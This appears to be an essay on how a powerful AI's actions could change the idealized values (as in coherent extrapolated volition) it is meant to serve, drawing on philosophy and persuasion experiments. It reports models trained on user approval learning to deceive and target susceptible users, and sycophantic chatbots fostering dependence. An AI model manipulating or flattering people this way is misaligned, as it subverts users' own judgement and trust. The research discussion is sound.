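# When an AI's actions change the values it is meant to follow

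## What does it mean for an AI to change the values it serves?

People often ask for things they would not want if they understood their situation better. Some proposals would therefore have a very powerful AI aim at people's extrapolated volition (also called their idealized values), which is what they would want after specified improvements in their knowledge, reasoning and self-understanding. An AI that powerful would also change the people it works for by affecting where they live, what they learn, whom they meet and what they get used to. Someone whose life had gone differently may reach different conclusions on reflection, so the AI's own choices can change the values it is aiming at.

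The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky put forward in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as the goal for a superintelligent AI.

Yudkowsky begins with a small case. Fred has to choose between two boxes, A and B, exactly one of which holds a diamond. He wants the diamond, guesses that it is in A, and asks for A, but it is in B. A helper who knows this and gives him A has done what he said without helping him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for A but his volition is for B, and gives several reasons. Fred wanted the diamond and chose A only because he guessed wrong. He would have chosen B if he had known the facts. He will also predictably regret choosing A, whereas B would satisfy him.

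All these tests agree because none of the helper's options changes Fred's wish for a diamond. Yudkowsky lists what the helper might do: advise Fred to switch, let him look inside, hand him B, destroy A with a flamethrower, secretly move the diamond into A, or let him get it wrong so that he learns to choose more carefully. Some of these change the world, and others change Fred's beliefs or habits.

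Extending this to a goal for a superintelligence is much harder. Yudkowsky next imagines a Fred who is a hunter-gatherer and has never heard of AI, and asks Fred's volition what an AI's code should look like. Supplying one missing fact won't be enough, because Fred would need years of education and answers to moral questions he can't yet pose. Different possible futures of the same Fred would also probably write different AIs. Yudkowsky uses "dynamic" for whatever procedure reads Fred's brain, adds what the AI knows, and returns Fred's volition, but he does not say how the procedure would work.

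CEV applies such a procedure to humankind. It extrapolates what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI acts where those wishes agree and leaves options open where humankind's course is too hard to predict. Yudkowsky intends this as a starting point, since extrapolated humanity may rewrite the procedure or replace it with something that isn't an extrapolation.

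### Who counts, and what they value

Someone has to decide whose volitions to extrapolate. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later outline of the proposal, calls this group the extrapolation base and includes everyone now alive, because that is a simple line for people to agree on. Yudkowsky had also started with the billions of people then alive, and left their extrapolated majority to decide whether to add chimpanzees later.

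An AI's choices can change who exists and whom its decisions affect, and democratic theory has a similar problem. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, discuss the principle that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. The idea has roots in Justinian's law code, and the political scientist Robert Dahl gave it a modern wording. But whom a decision affects often depends on what people decide. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, illustrates this objection, which comes from the philosopher Robert Goodin, with a choice between two options. One would significantly change only Ann's situation, and the other only Ben's (names added). If only those whose situation changes should vote, then Ann alone should have voted if her option wins, and Ben alone if his does, so nobody can know who should vote until the result is in. Goodin's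 answer is to include everyone whom any of the options could affect, and he accepts that in principle this gives virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything. Lagerspetz replies that the principle then can't draw boundaries between electorates, which is what people wanted it for. Future people are a further complication, though Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, denies that we can affect people several generations away, so in his view excluding them from today's decisions doesn't violate the principle.

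If the list of people whose values count is fixed before the AI acts, the AI's actions can't change who is on it, though only by decree. Its actions can still change what those people value. Both kinds of change are cases of decision-dependence, in which the standard for judging a decision varies with which decision the AI takes. Second-order circularity is decision-dependence that comes through what the included people value rather than through who they are.

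Two additions to the story of Fred show what this requires. Suppose the helper lies and tells Fred that he has seen the diamond in box A. Fred now asks for A more firmly than before, but his volition hasn't changed, because he would pick B if he knew the truth. Suppose instead that the helper spends ten years introducing Fred to shell collecting, among friends who love shells and find diamonds a bit vulgar. Nobody tells him anything false. By the end he would rather have a shell, and no fact about the boxes will change his mind. If further reflection wouldn't change it either, his volition is now for a shell, and a helper who brings him one is giving him what he wants on reflection. Whether reflection would undo ten years of such influence is a hard question. It depends on whether people who start from different experiences reason their way to the same conclusions.

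The helper needn't have meant any harm. Friends, teachers and towns do this to people all the time.

Yudkowsky noticed that CEV has this problem. His AI takes into account the objections people will have later as well as the ones they have now: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." But by then, those people will have spent years in a world that the AI helped to make. To choose an action, the AI needs to predict what people will value, which depends on the action it chooses. Yudkowsky writes that CEV's output is "one of the major forces shaping the future", and that he is still thinking about "the order-of-evaluation problem to prevent this from becoming an infinite recursion".

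He returns to order of evaluation near the end of the essay, when a reader suggests that the wisest people's volitions might make a better goal. He replies that you can't define wisdom as whatever you would call wisdom if you were wiser, but you can ask what you would call wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, then put the question to that improved version of yourself, and repeat until the answer stops changing. The extrapolation has to start from the person as they are now. This is a sensible reply to a loop inside the extrapolation, where a person's idea of improvement depends on the improved person, but it doesn't settle which "current" person to start from once the AI has begun to change people.

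Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) seems to require an AI to read people's minds more than once, because it proceeds in rounds and waits for decisions that humanity has not yet made. The people the AI consults in a later round will have lived through the earlier ones, so its actions may already have changed their values. An AI could avoid this by reading everyone's mind only once, before it does anything.

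He does want the AI to be restrained. He guesses that people would want something like emergency first aid from it, plus a small set of background rules, and he thinks it would do harm by arguing with people about their values. That restraint should reduce its influence on them. But one background rule he would like removed is that people grow old, weaken and lose neurons. People who had stopped ageing would presumably think differently about careers, children and risk, even if the AI never spoke to anyone. Arbital makes the general point that we can't have the AI simply predict what civilizations will think in a thousand years and adopt that, since the AI itself affects what they will think.

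### City and Wild

A little notation makes the dependence exact. Let *a* be an option open to the AI, and let s(a) be the minds of the people in the extrapolation base after the AI has taken it. Let E be the idealization procedure, the rule that takes people's minds as they are and returns their idealized values. E plays the part of Yudkowsky's dynamic, with the job of combining many people into one set of values built in. The produced values of option *a* are then

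V_a = E(s(a)).

The starting values, V_0, are what E returns for people's minds at a fixed date before the AI acts. The AI can work out V_a without carrying out the option by predicting s(a) and applying E to the prediction.

Second-order circularity occurs when V_a differs from V_b for some pair of options *a* and *b*. For this to happen, the options must leave people with different minds, and E must fail to cancel the difference. E corrects the change that the lie about the diamond makes to Fred's mind, but it may not correct the change made by the ten years of shells.

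Suppose an AI that predicts perfectly has to plan a region. It can build City, with dense housing, theatres and trains, or leave the place as Wild, mostly forest and wetland with a few villages. The same people will live there either way, so the choice doesn't affect who counts. The scores below come from people's idealized values, and a higher score means they favour that option more.

| Whose idealized values | Score for City | Score for Wild |
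|---|---|---|
| People before the AI acts (V_0) | 6 | 4 |
| People after City (V_City) | 7 | 5 |
| People after Wild (V_Wild) | 2 | 9 |

E has already been applied in every row. The people in the City and Wild rows have all the facts about both options, including what forests and theatres are like, and have thought them through as far as E takes anyone. They still differ because they have lived differently, and in this example E does not remove that difference.

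Suppose the AI is instructed to do what these people would want on reflection. If that means the people who are there at the start, it builds City, which they would prefer by 6 to 4. But they aren't the ones who will live with the result, so it might seem fairer to score each option by the values it produces. City then gets 7 and Wild gets 9, so the AI leaves the region wild, even though the original people would have preferred City after full reflection. A more modest test is whether the people who end up with an option would, on reflection, prefer it to the other. Both options pass, City by 7 to 5 and Wild by 9 to 2, so this test doesn't determine which one the AI should choose.

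All of these are fair readings of the instruction. What a person "would want" is always conditional, and the idealization procedure specifies only part of the condition, that they knew more and had thought for longer. It doesn't specify what has happened to them in the meantime. This made no difference for Fred, who wanted the diamond whatever the helper did. Here the answer depends on what has happened to them. Looking for future regret worked well for the boxes, but in this case the person would have no regret either way.

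Yudkowsky gives a small example that goes the opposite way, in which a person won't want a banana tomorrow if they get one, but will complain indignantly that they wanted one if they don't. He calls this "muddle", meaning self-contradiction in a person's wants, and in his scheme muddle reduces the influence of those wants on what the AI does. I don't think City and Wild are a case of muddle, because no one's wants need be self-contradictory at any one time. Everybody in a given row could have consistent wants and agree with all their neighbours, so a check for coherence among people's wishes, run separately on each row, would find nothing wrong.

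Choosing Wild because 9 beats 7 also requires assuming that these scores, which come from different rows, can be compared. Within a row, a higher score means that people with those values prefer that option, but it is much less clear what a higher score means across rows. If we double both numbers in the City row, City gets 14 and Wild gets 10. People with those values still prefer City to Wild, and if the scores also govern how they choose between gambles, those choices stay the same too. Yet City now beats Wild by 14 to 9, so by the same reasoning the AI should build City.

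Philosophers and economists have long disputed whether there is a correct common scale for comparing how much two people want things. The same dispute arises over one group of people before and after their values change. Comparing 9 with 7 is defensible if strength of desire is a real quantity, of the same kind in both populations, but not if the scores only summarise what each population would choose. The starting values and the test of being glad afterwards are usable either way, because neither needs a comparison across rows. However, the starting values favour City, while the test of being glad afterwards allows either option.

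## How far do present AI systems change what people want?

City and Wild are invented, as are their inhabitants. Many experiments with real people show that talking to a chatbot changes their minds in some way, but hardly any test whether the change would survive idealization. Most measured opinions, some measured choices, and a few measured the same people again weeks or months later. None measured what people would want with full information and long reflection, so none shows that an AI has changed anyone's idealized values.

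### Opinions and moral judgements

The largest experiments are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points toward its position, compared with a control group. Models were most persuasive when prompted to supply facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

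A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations. The 6,923 participants didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. On policy questions, the AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters included four world champions, and they had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research to prepare. The AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly a debater's length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

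Someone who comes to support a policy after reading 37 claims, some of them false, may still want the same things and have changed their mind only about how to get them. That would be the same kind of case as the lie about the diamond, which the idealization procedure E could correct.

People's judgements about their own conduct are a little closer to values. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them too readily. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then asked 800 participants to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more balanced one. On seven-point scales, the flattered group rated themselves about one point more in the right and about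 half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger among 804 people who read about invented conflicts. The journal version, published under the same title in 2026, reports three experiments with 2,405 people and again finds less willingness to make amends. These results don't necessarily show a change in values, because a person can think apologies matter a great deal and still decide that they don't owe this one, particularly after talking to a chatbot that seldom mentions the other side.

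*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's moral standards. In the study, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated misdeeds, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale of immorality. A chatbot then argued for a milder view of misdeeds a participant had rated above the midpoint and a harsher view of those rated below it. Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for, by 1.3 points towards harshness and 0.4 towards leniency. Some of this shift could be chance, because the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and people who give an extreme rating tend to give a less extreme one next time. The control ratings would show little of this drift, because they averaged close to the middle, where it would mostly cancel out. Teng and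 colleagues report further analyses that rule out this explanation, but only 26 people contributed to the comparison for harshness.

A chatbot may shift people's priorities even when it recommends nothing. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 US adults advise strangers on real dilemmas. Some discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, using a prompt that named no values and told the model not to recommend anything. The rest read a fixed text produced by the same models. Everyone then filled in a standard questionnaire about what matters to them in life. Those who had chatted gave more weight to personal values relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations depending on the model. Most of the shift was in self-enhancement, which covers values such as achievement and power. Rahman and colleagues distinguish a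 person's underlying ranking of values, which usually takes years to change, from the priorities active during a particular judgement, and they claim only to have shifted the priorities.

### Choices

Questionnaire answers have no consequences for the person giving them, so some researchers have looked at what people do. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) marked a random fifth of the titles in a real e-book catalogue as sponsored, then let 2,012 frequent readers choose a book. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of readers picked one, barely more than chance. With a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, 26.8% did. When the chatbot was instructed to promote them, 61.2% did. Readers could then swap their book for a dollar, and about a third kept the book whether or not the chatbot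 had promoted it.

In the last of the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average compared with a chat about something neutral, while talking to a canvasser raised them by about 7 pence.

These are real choices, but they don't necessarily come from new wants. A reader who wanted an entertaining novel and trusted the chatbot's recommendation still wants an entertaining novel.

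*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a change closer to Fred's ten years among shell collectors. In a trial with 1,364 Americans, some discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, and others had no chatbot. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the flattering one narrowed the gap between people's inclination to seek advice from friends and family and their inclination to seek it from the AI by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. People who used the flattering chatbot also reported less satisfaction with their social lives, at 5.51 against 5.70. Both effects are about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the amount of time people spent with others didn't change. People had got used to a listener who took no effort, and their friends and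 family seemed slightly worse by comparison, without anyone having argued that friends were overrated. Whom to turn to for advice is a preference about how to live, although the trial measured it while people were still using the chatbot.

### How much of it lasts

Most of these effects shrink or disappear when researchers go back to the same people.

| Study and measure | Straight after | Later |
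|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025: policy opinions after talking to GPT-4o | Full effect | 36–42% of it left after one month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: policy opinions after talking to AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after a median of ten months |
| The same, after talking to a human persuader | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, too small to tell from zero |
| The same, donations | AI 14.7 points of the bonus ahead of canvassers | No detectable effect of either after 4.5 months |
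| Teng and colleagues: immorality ratings pushed up | From 3.2 to 4.4 | 4.7 after two weeks |
| Teng and colleagues: immorality ratings pushed down | From 7.5 to 7.1 | 7.0 after two weeks |
| Rahman and colleagues: weight on personal values | 0.31–0.43 scale points | Near zero one task later |

The ten-month figure comes from a survey in September 2026, in which 2,782 people rated the policies again. The researchers hadn't preregistered it, but it is the longest follow-up here and much larger than the one by Teng and colleagues. When Teng and colleagues directly compared the ratings taken straight after the chat with those taken later, they found no significant difference, although they describe the effect as growing over the two weeks.

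So a single conversation has little lasting effect on most people. Consulting an assistant every day for years is a different sort of influence, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. A small change could also matter more if it went the same way for everyone, and all three commercial models in Rahman and colleagues' experiment moved people towards personal values.

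### Everyday use

Experiments assign people a chatbot and a topic, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations that people chose to have. The study used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. It looked for conversations that could give users a false picture of reality, and for those in which users had the assistant make moral judgements or value-laden decisions for them. Severe cases were rare, with even the most common kind, a false picture of reality, found in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

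Sharma and colleagues give an example of a distorted value judgement that could have come from the planning of City and Wild. A person who thinks a forest matters discusses a plan to clear it, and the assistant presses them to put economic needs first. Sharma and colleagues call this disempowering because the person's judgement no longer fits their own values. That definition works only if the person's values stay fixed, so that the judgement can be compared with them. It would miss Fred, whose judgement in favour of shells fits his values by the end of the ten years. The ratings also measure potential harm, since a transcript seldom shows what the person went on to believe or do. Exceptions included users who sent messages the AI had drafted and came back regretting it, with remarks like "it wasn't me".

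Users gave the conversations with moderate or severe potential more thumbs-up ratings than usual. In a related earlier experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to earn approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

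Simulated users have no values to change, so the experiment shows only what training can produce in a model. Later work suggests that real people do give the kind of approval it relied on. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated flattering replies about 9% higher in quality. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. These findings don't establish that people would reward manipulation, and Sharma and colleagues' ratings come only from users who chose to leave feedback.

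AI could also change people much more slowly, through a feedback loop. Models learn from what people write, people absorb what models write, and the next models learn from those people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that this loop entrenches what people already believe and value until their views lose their variety. It sets out a Bayesian model in which the loop can lead a population to settle on a false belief, and presents what it calls the first real-world evidence that the loop exists. Rahman and colleagues later found evidence of one part of such a loop. The advice people wrote kept words and ideas from their own chats with AI. The study found no sign that people's values or advice had become more alike, but each person had only one conversation.

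### Influence without argument

A chatbot has little except words to work with. An AI that could build City or leave the region as Wild would have many other ways of changing people, whether or not it meant to. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, bring together research on how preferences form, and the main channels are these:

- Surroundings. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that the conditions people grow up in, especially economic security, shape their core values, and that societies change as new generations replace old ones. Scarcity also pulls people's attention towards urgent needs.
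- Habit. After choosing something, people often come to like it more and the rejected option less, mostly where their preference was weak to begin with. Having put time or money into a course of action also makes them less willing to drop it.
- Tools and media. A tool makes some actions easy and others awkward, and a medium makes some things easy to notice. People learn to want what they have found they can do.
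- Education. Parents and schools set out to teach fairness and self-control, and most people think they should.
- Other people. Desires and norms spread by imitation, so it matters who meets whom. In one experiment, software agents that encouraged cooperation only between selected pairs of people raised cooperation across the whole network. An AI could change someone it never talks to by changing what their friends believe.
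- Being asked. The wording of a question affects the preference people report, and, as Rahman and colleagues note, people who tailor a message to an audience later judge its subject in line with what they wrote. An AI that surveys people's values may shift them slightly by doing so.

Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as layered, from passing wants through practical goals and commitments to broad values. Ten-minute chats are a poor way to change broad values, but upbringing clearly shapes them. Most of the research on upbringing and habit predates present AI, so it shows that these channels influence people but not how far AI systems already use them. Researchers also cannot randomly assign children to grow up in City or Wild.

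### Measurements closer to idealized values

Researchers could come closer to testing people's idealized values by telling them exactly how someone had influenced them, presenting the best case against the change, and checking whether the change persisted.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards argued for the theory with some of them, and their belief in it rose by 13.6 points out of 100. The researchers then told these participants that the model had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. With the ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose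 by 11.9 points and again ended below where it had started.

This is good evidence that disclosure and rebuttal can undo a belief that rests on false claims, but weaker evidence about reflection in general. Reflection that only removed the AI's influence would have returned people to their starting point, but these people moved past it, presumably because the second conversation was itself one-sided persuasion. The researchers also measured the corrected belief straight away. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) cites reviews finding that even detailed corrections rarely remove every trace of a false claim. And when Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief by 4.6 points while making far fewer false claims that could be corrected.

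Preferences may be harder to reverse than beliefs. After the e-book experiment, Salvi and colleagues told readers which books were sponsored and let them reconsider. In the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, and most readers who had chosen to keep theirs did not change their minds. However, the researchers offered no arguments against the books, and some readers had probably found one they liked.

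Warning people in advance can help them resist persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with 1,500 people, disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade cut its persuasive effect by 6.7 points out of 100. Salvi and colleagues tried a warning together with a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, but 55.5% of readers still chose a promoted book, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

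A better experiment would study preferences about how to live, and would run for much longer. Researchers could randomly assign people assistants that encourage different ways of living for a year, say one that favours ambition and one that favours free time, with a third group who get neither. They would then tell everyone what the assistants had been doing, give all three groups the same facts and the strongest arguments on each side, and several months later ask again how they want to live. If the groups still differed, the influence would have survived a rough version of E, and comparison with the third group would show whose preferences had changed. However, a year is much shorter than Fred's ten, and a debriefing is a weak substitute for the reflection E requires, so even a lasting difference might disappear if people could think for longer.

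## Would ideal reflection cancel the AI's influence?

The idealization procedure E is meant to remove people's mistakes, so perhaps it would also remove the AI's influence. V_a would then be the same for every option, and an AI could change people's opinions, friends and habits without changing its target.

The argument for this is partly right. Manipulation often works by giving someone a false belief or by exploiting a weakness in their reasoning. E supplies true beliefs and repairs the reasoning, so any want that depended on a mistake should disappear, whoever caused the mistake.

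### What better information can remove

Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives three cases in which information plainly improves what someone wants. A thirsty person no longer wants to drink from a glass after learning that it holds poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged changes their mind on learning that he is the defence attorney, not the accused. A philosopher reconsiders becoming a lifeguard on hearing that lifeguards earn even less. These corrections work whatever caused the mistake. If an AI had told the thirsty person that the poison was water, learning the truth would still remove the desire to drink it.

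E can also correct errors in reasoning. An AI might persuade a town to drain a wetland by describing ten flooded houses in detail and never mentioning the thousands that stayed dry. Its statements would all be true, but people who had all the figures and understood probability well would give the ten houses their proper weight.

Complete information also includes how a person came to want what they want. Suppose Fred's helper had surrounded him with shell collectors because shells are cheaper than diamonds. Fred might be disgusted to learn this and give up shells. Or he might not care, because knowing why he likes shells doesn't make them any less pretty. People who learn that they enjoy spicy food because they grew up eating it seldom stop enjoying it.

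Life in City could change people in ways that involve no mistake. They might become restless when it is quiet, or grow fond of a particular theatre. They might come to judge a day by how many interesting people they met, while someone from Wild judges it by how much they noticed on a walk. Giving them both more facts about the two places won't resolve this difference, because each will use their own standard to decide which facts are important.

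Some knowledge can't be gained without a change in values. Philosophers call becoming a parent or moving to a new country a transformative experience. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience*, such experiences teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and change their core preferences. Villiger (2024) points out that anyone facing one must choose whether to decide by their past, present or transformed preferences, usually without knowing what the transformed ones will be. E faces a version of this problem. If the only way to understand parenthood fully is to become a parent, E can't fully inform a childless person without also giving them a parent's priorities.

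### How an action reaches idealized values

The AI's actions can affect the result of reflection by changing the mind that reflection starts from. This happens in City and Wild, where people reason equally well but begin with different attachments.

Reflection may also be path dependent, meaning that where people end up depends on the order in which they meet experiences and arguments, even if everyone eventually meets the same ones. As a toy model of when this would happen, let a number stand for someone's view of forests, positive if they lean towards keeping them and negative if towards clearing them. Suppose each round of reflection halves the number, because people keep noticing what their own side has overlooked. Two people who start at +1 and −1 are then only about 0.002 apart after ten rounds. Now suppose people trust arguments more when they already lean that way, so that each round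 doubles the number. Two people who start almost in agreement, at +0.01 and −0.01, are about 20 apart after ten rounds. In this second case, the first argument someone hears can determine where they end up, so an AI that influences what people hear first can determine it without hiding anything.

Much of ordinary life depends on chance. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) imagines a person who meets someone named Suzy, moves to Delaware with her, reads the Stoics she loves, and starts spending time with libertarians. He thinks that reflection with full information might depend on chance just as much.

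An AI can also affect someone by changing the people they reflect with. CEV extrapolates what people would want if they had grown up further together, so one person's idealized values depend partly on everyone else's minds. A woman might live far from the region and never have her own life touched by the AI. But if she reflects with people who have spent twenty years in Wild, she will hear different things from them than if they had spent those years in City, so she may reach different conclusions even though she starts with the same mind. E could have everyone reflect alone instead, but then nobody could point out what they had missed.

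Finally, people have views about what good reflection is. CEV is based on what people would want if they were closer to the people they wish they were, so it depends on their meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer or how their preferences may change. People in City might wish to be quicker and more sociable, while people in Wild might wish to be calmer, so the same instruction would move them in opposite directions. Someone who has spent years with a flattering assistant might believe that they think best when nobody contradicts them.

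A designer could try to block these routes by giving everyone the same reading list and companions, or by running the reflection in many different orders and averaging the results. But the designer would have to choose the list, the companions and the method of averaging. If these choices affect the outcome, something has to make one choice better than another.

### Insight and brainwashing

Carlsmith looks for that something and doesn't find it. He examines the view that you should value whatever an idealized version of you would value, and that it is valuable for you because that version would value it. He had treated this view as his best guess about what value is.

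He begins with Clippy, an imaginary robot that has "maximize paperclips" written in a special slot in its program. Engineers could make Clippy far more intelligent and then look in the slot to check that its goal hadn't changed. People have no such slot. Their beliefs, wants, habits and intuitions are mixed together and often conflict, and idealization is meant to turn this mixture into a coherent set of values. Nobody can check the result against the values the person had all along, because on this view the result defines those values. Nor can anyone check it against an independent truth about what is valuable, because on this view there isn't one.

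So we need some other way to identify the right procedure. Carlsmith argues that full information, the most natural candidate, leaves too much open. If facts alone can't determine what people should want for its own sake, a complete set of facts can't either. Someone who knows everything still has to decide how much weight to give a strong intuition against a simple principle, or one love against another.

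Carlsmith then considers letting people's own views about reflection decide. But those views conflict too, and may depend on what someone has read recently. This option also puts those views beyond criticism, yet a person who learns that their favourite method of reflection would make them give up something they cherish might reasonably conclude that the method is at fault. Asking which method people would choose after being idealized is circular, because we would first need a method for idealizing them. Requiring the idealized person to approve of the method doesn't help either. Someone brainwashed into loving paperclips may well be grateful for the brainwashing, so many bad methods would pass this test.

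In one of Carlsmith's examples, you think of yourself as an altruist and learn that a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would turn you into one too. The novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors. Should your idealized self have read it? Before reading it, you might call its effect brainwashing, but afterwards you would say that it had shown you a better way to live. Carlsmith asks which description is correct, and doubts that any fact about the world settles it.

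He considers one possible test: whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. If a speaker could talk you into anything, you have reason to distrust what they talked you into. However, people's attachment to their home town is similar, since they would have grown attached to a different one if they had been raised there. The test would also miss the novel if its effect depends on its content.

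Suppose an AI can either publish this novel or suppress it. If E has everyone read every book, people end up as egoists. If E leaves the novel out and removes its effect from anyone who has read it, people stay altruists. Either rule would stop the AI from influencing the result, but whoever wrote the rule would have decided between altruism and egoism. If E instead lets people choose their own reading, altruists who know what the novel does can refuse it, but those who read it because the AI published it will be glad they did and will see nothing to correct.

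Carlsmith concludes that each person has to decide which of their hypothetical selves to listen to, and he treats those selves as advisers without final authority. That works for someone thinking about their own life, who can ignore the advice, but an AI instructed to act on the output of E isn't free to ignore it. Either its designers choose the procedure in advance, or people choose it later, when the AI may already have changed how they choose.

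### Advisers who know everything

Philosophers ran into similar difficulties earlier, while arguing about what makes a life go well. According to full-information accounts, what is good for a person is what they would want for themselves if they fully understood the different ways their life could go. Sidgwick, Rawls and Railton developed or endorsed versions of this idea. It requires an imaginary, fully informed version of the person, called the Ideal Advisor, who knows what each possible life would be like to live.

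Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the approach is unworkable. One of his examples is the first kiss. A person could have many different first kisses, and an adviser comparing them needs to know what each would be like. But after a few, the adviser can no longer experience the next as someone who has never kissed anyone. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* outlines the two arrangements Sobel considers. The adviser could live the possible lives one after another, but then the earlier ones affect how it experiences the later ones. Or it could forget each life before starting the next, but then its verdicts may contradict each other, and some further rule has to combine them.

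Rosati (1995) makes a related objection in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*. She argues that an adviser able to appreciate lives that call for different sensibilities would be so changeable that it would have no personality of its own with which to prefer one. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) contrasts choosing between licorice and peach ice cream with choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. The choice of ice cream leaves your tastes as they were, but choosing one of the lives means developing or stifling certain sensibilities, and you have to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life.

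She also argues that people may have no reason to care what such an adviser wants. The adviser may need emotional capacities that the person lacks, and so may come to care about things the person doesn't. Someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them who loves chocolate would. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies by including a person's ideals among the motives the account starts from, so that the account can reflect the sort of person they hope to become. An AI that changes people's ideals would then also change their advisers.

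Norlin doubts that Rosati has shown such an adviser to be impossible. He also notes that her objections apply only if the adviser knows everything, so they might not apply to one who knows only as much as the person is capable of knowing. Gwern replies to Sobel by dropping the requirement that the adviser never make a mistake. These replies make idealization look more feasible, but they don't make it better at cancelling the AI's influence, and Norlin's could make it worse. What people are capable of appreciating depends on how they have lived, so someone raised in City might never be able to grasp what people see in Wild, and then their adviser couldn't grasp it either.

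Yudkowsky responds to Sobel's objections in the discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. He points out that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin a great idea, and he doesn't want this to count as a reason to give him any. He thinks the adviser should know how an addict would feel but judge the addiction by the values Yudkowsky has now. Such an adviser could study life in City and Wild without being converted to either, and could perhaps understand the egoist novel without becoming an egoist. This would avoid much of the trouble about order. But the adviser relies on the values people have now, and if the AI has been at work for ten years, it has helped to form those values.

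In 2005, the philosopher David Enoch asked a more basic question: why should anyone who thinks that wants make things good idealize them at all? Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, summarises Enoch's comparison with a watch. It makes sense to keep a watch charged and clean because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads. If the reading determined the time, the watch would be right whatever its condition. Likewise, improving people's wants makes sense if the improved wants are a better guide to what is good. If wants make things good, Enoch sees no reason to prefer the improved ones.

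Sobel replies that people can be wrong about what the things they want are like. Someone who longs to marry their high school sweetheart, not knowing that the two of them are incompatible, wants a marriage they couldn't have. An accurate forecast would show whether they want the marriage as it would really be. Sobel compares this to a careful ice cream tasting, in which the organisers vary the order of the flavours and have people cleanse their palates. They can do this without any view about which flavour should win.

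This is a good answer to Enoch, but it also shows how little influence idealization can be expected to remove. It gives a reason to correct Fred's false belief about where the diamond is, but not to undo the effect of his ten years among shell collectors, because he now knows exactly what shells and diamonds are like and wants the shell as it is. The tasting works because cleansing the palate resets it between flavours, and nothing comparable returns Fred to who he was before he met his friends.

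### If every starting point led to the same values

Another defense of the hopeful argument is that people who start with different values might still end up with the same ones, given enough time and information. Then E(s(a)) would equal E(s(b)) for every pair of options *a* and *b*, and second-order circularity would disappear. The AI could still change what people want today, but not their idealized values.

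Even partial agreement would help, because the groups could give different scores and still rank the options in the same order. If people after Wild scored City at 3 and Wild at 2, instead of City at 2 and Wild at 9, all three groups in the table would prefer City. However, a real planner would choose among millions of possible regions, many of them nearly as good as the best. Small differences in values could then change which plan ranks highest, even if everyone agreed about which plans were terrible.

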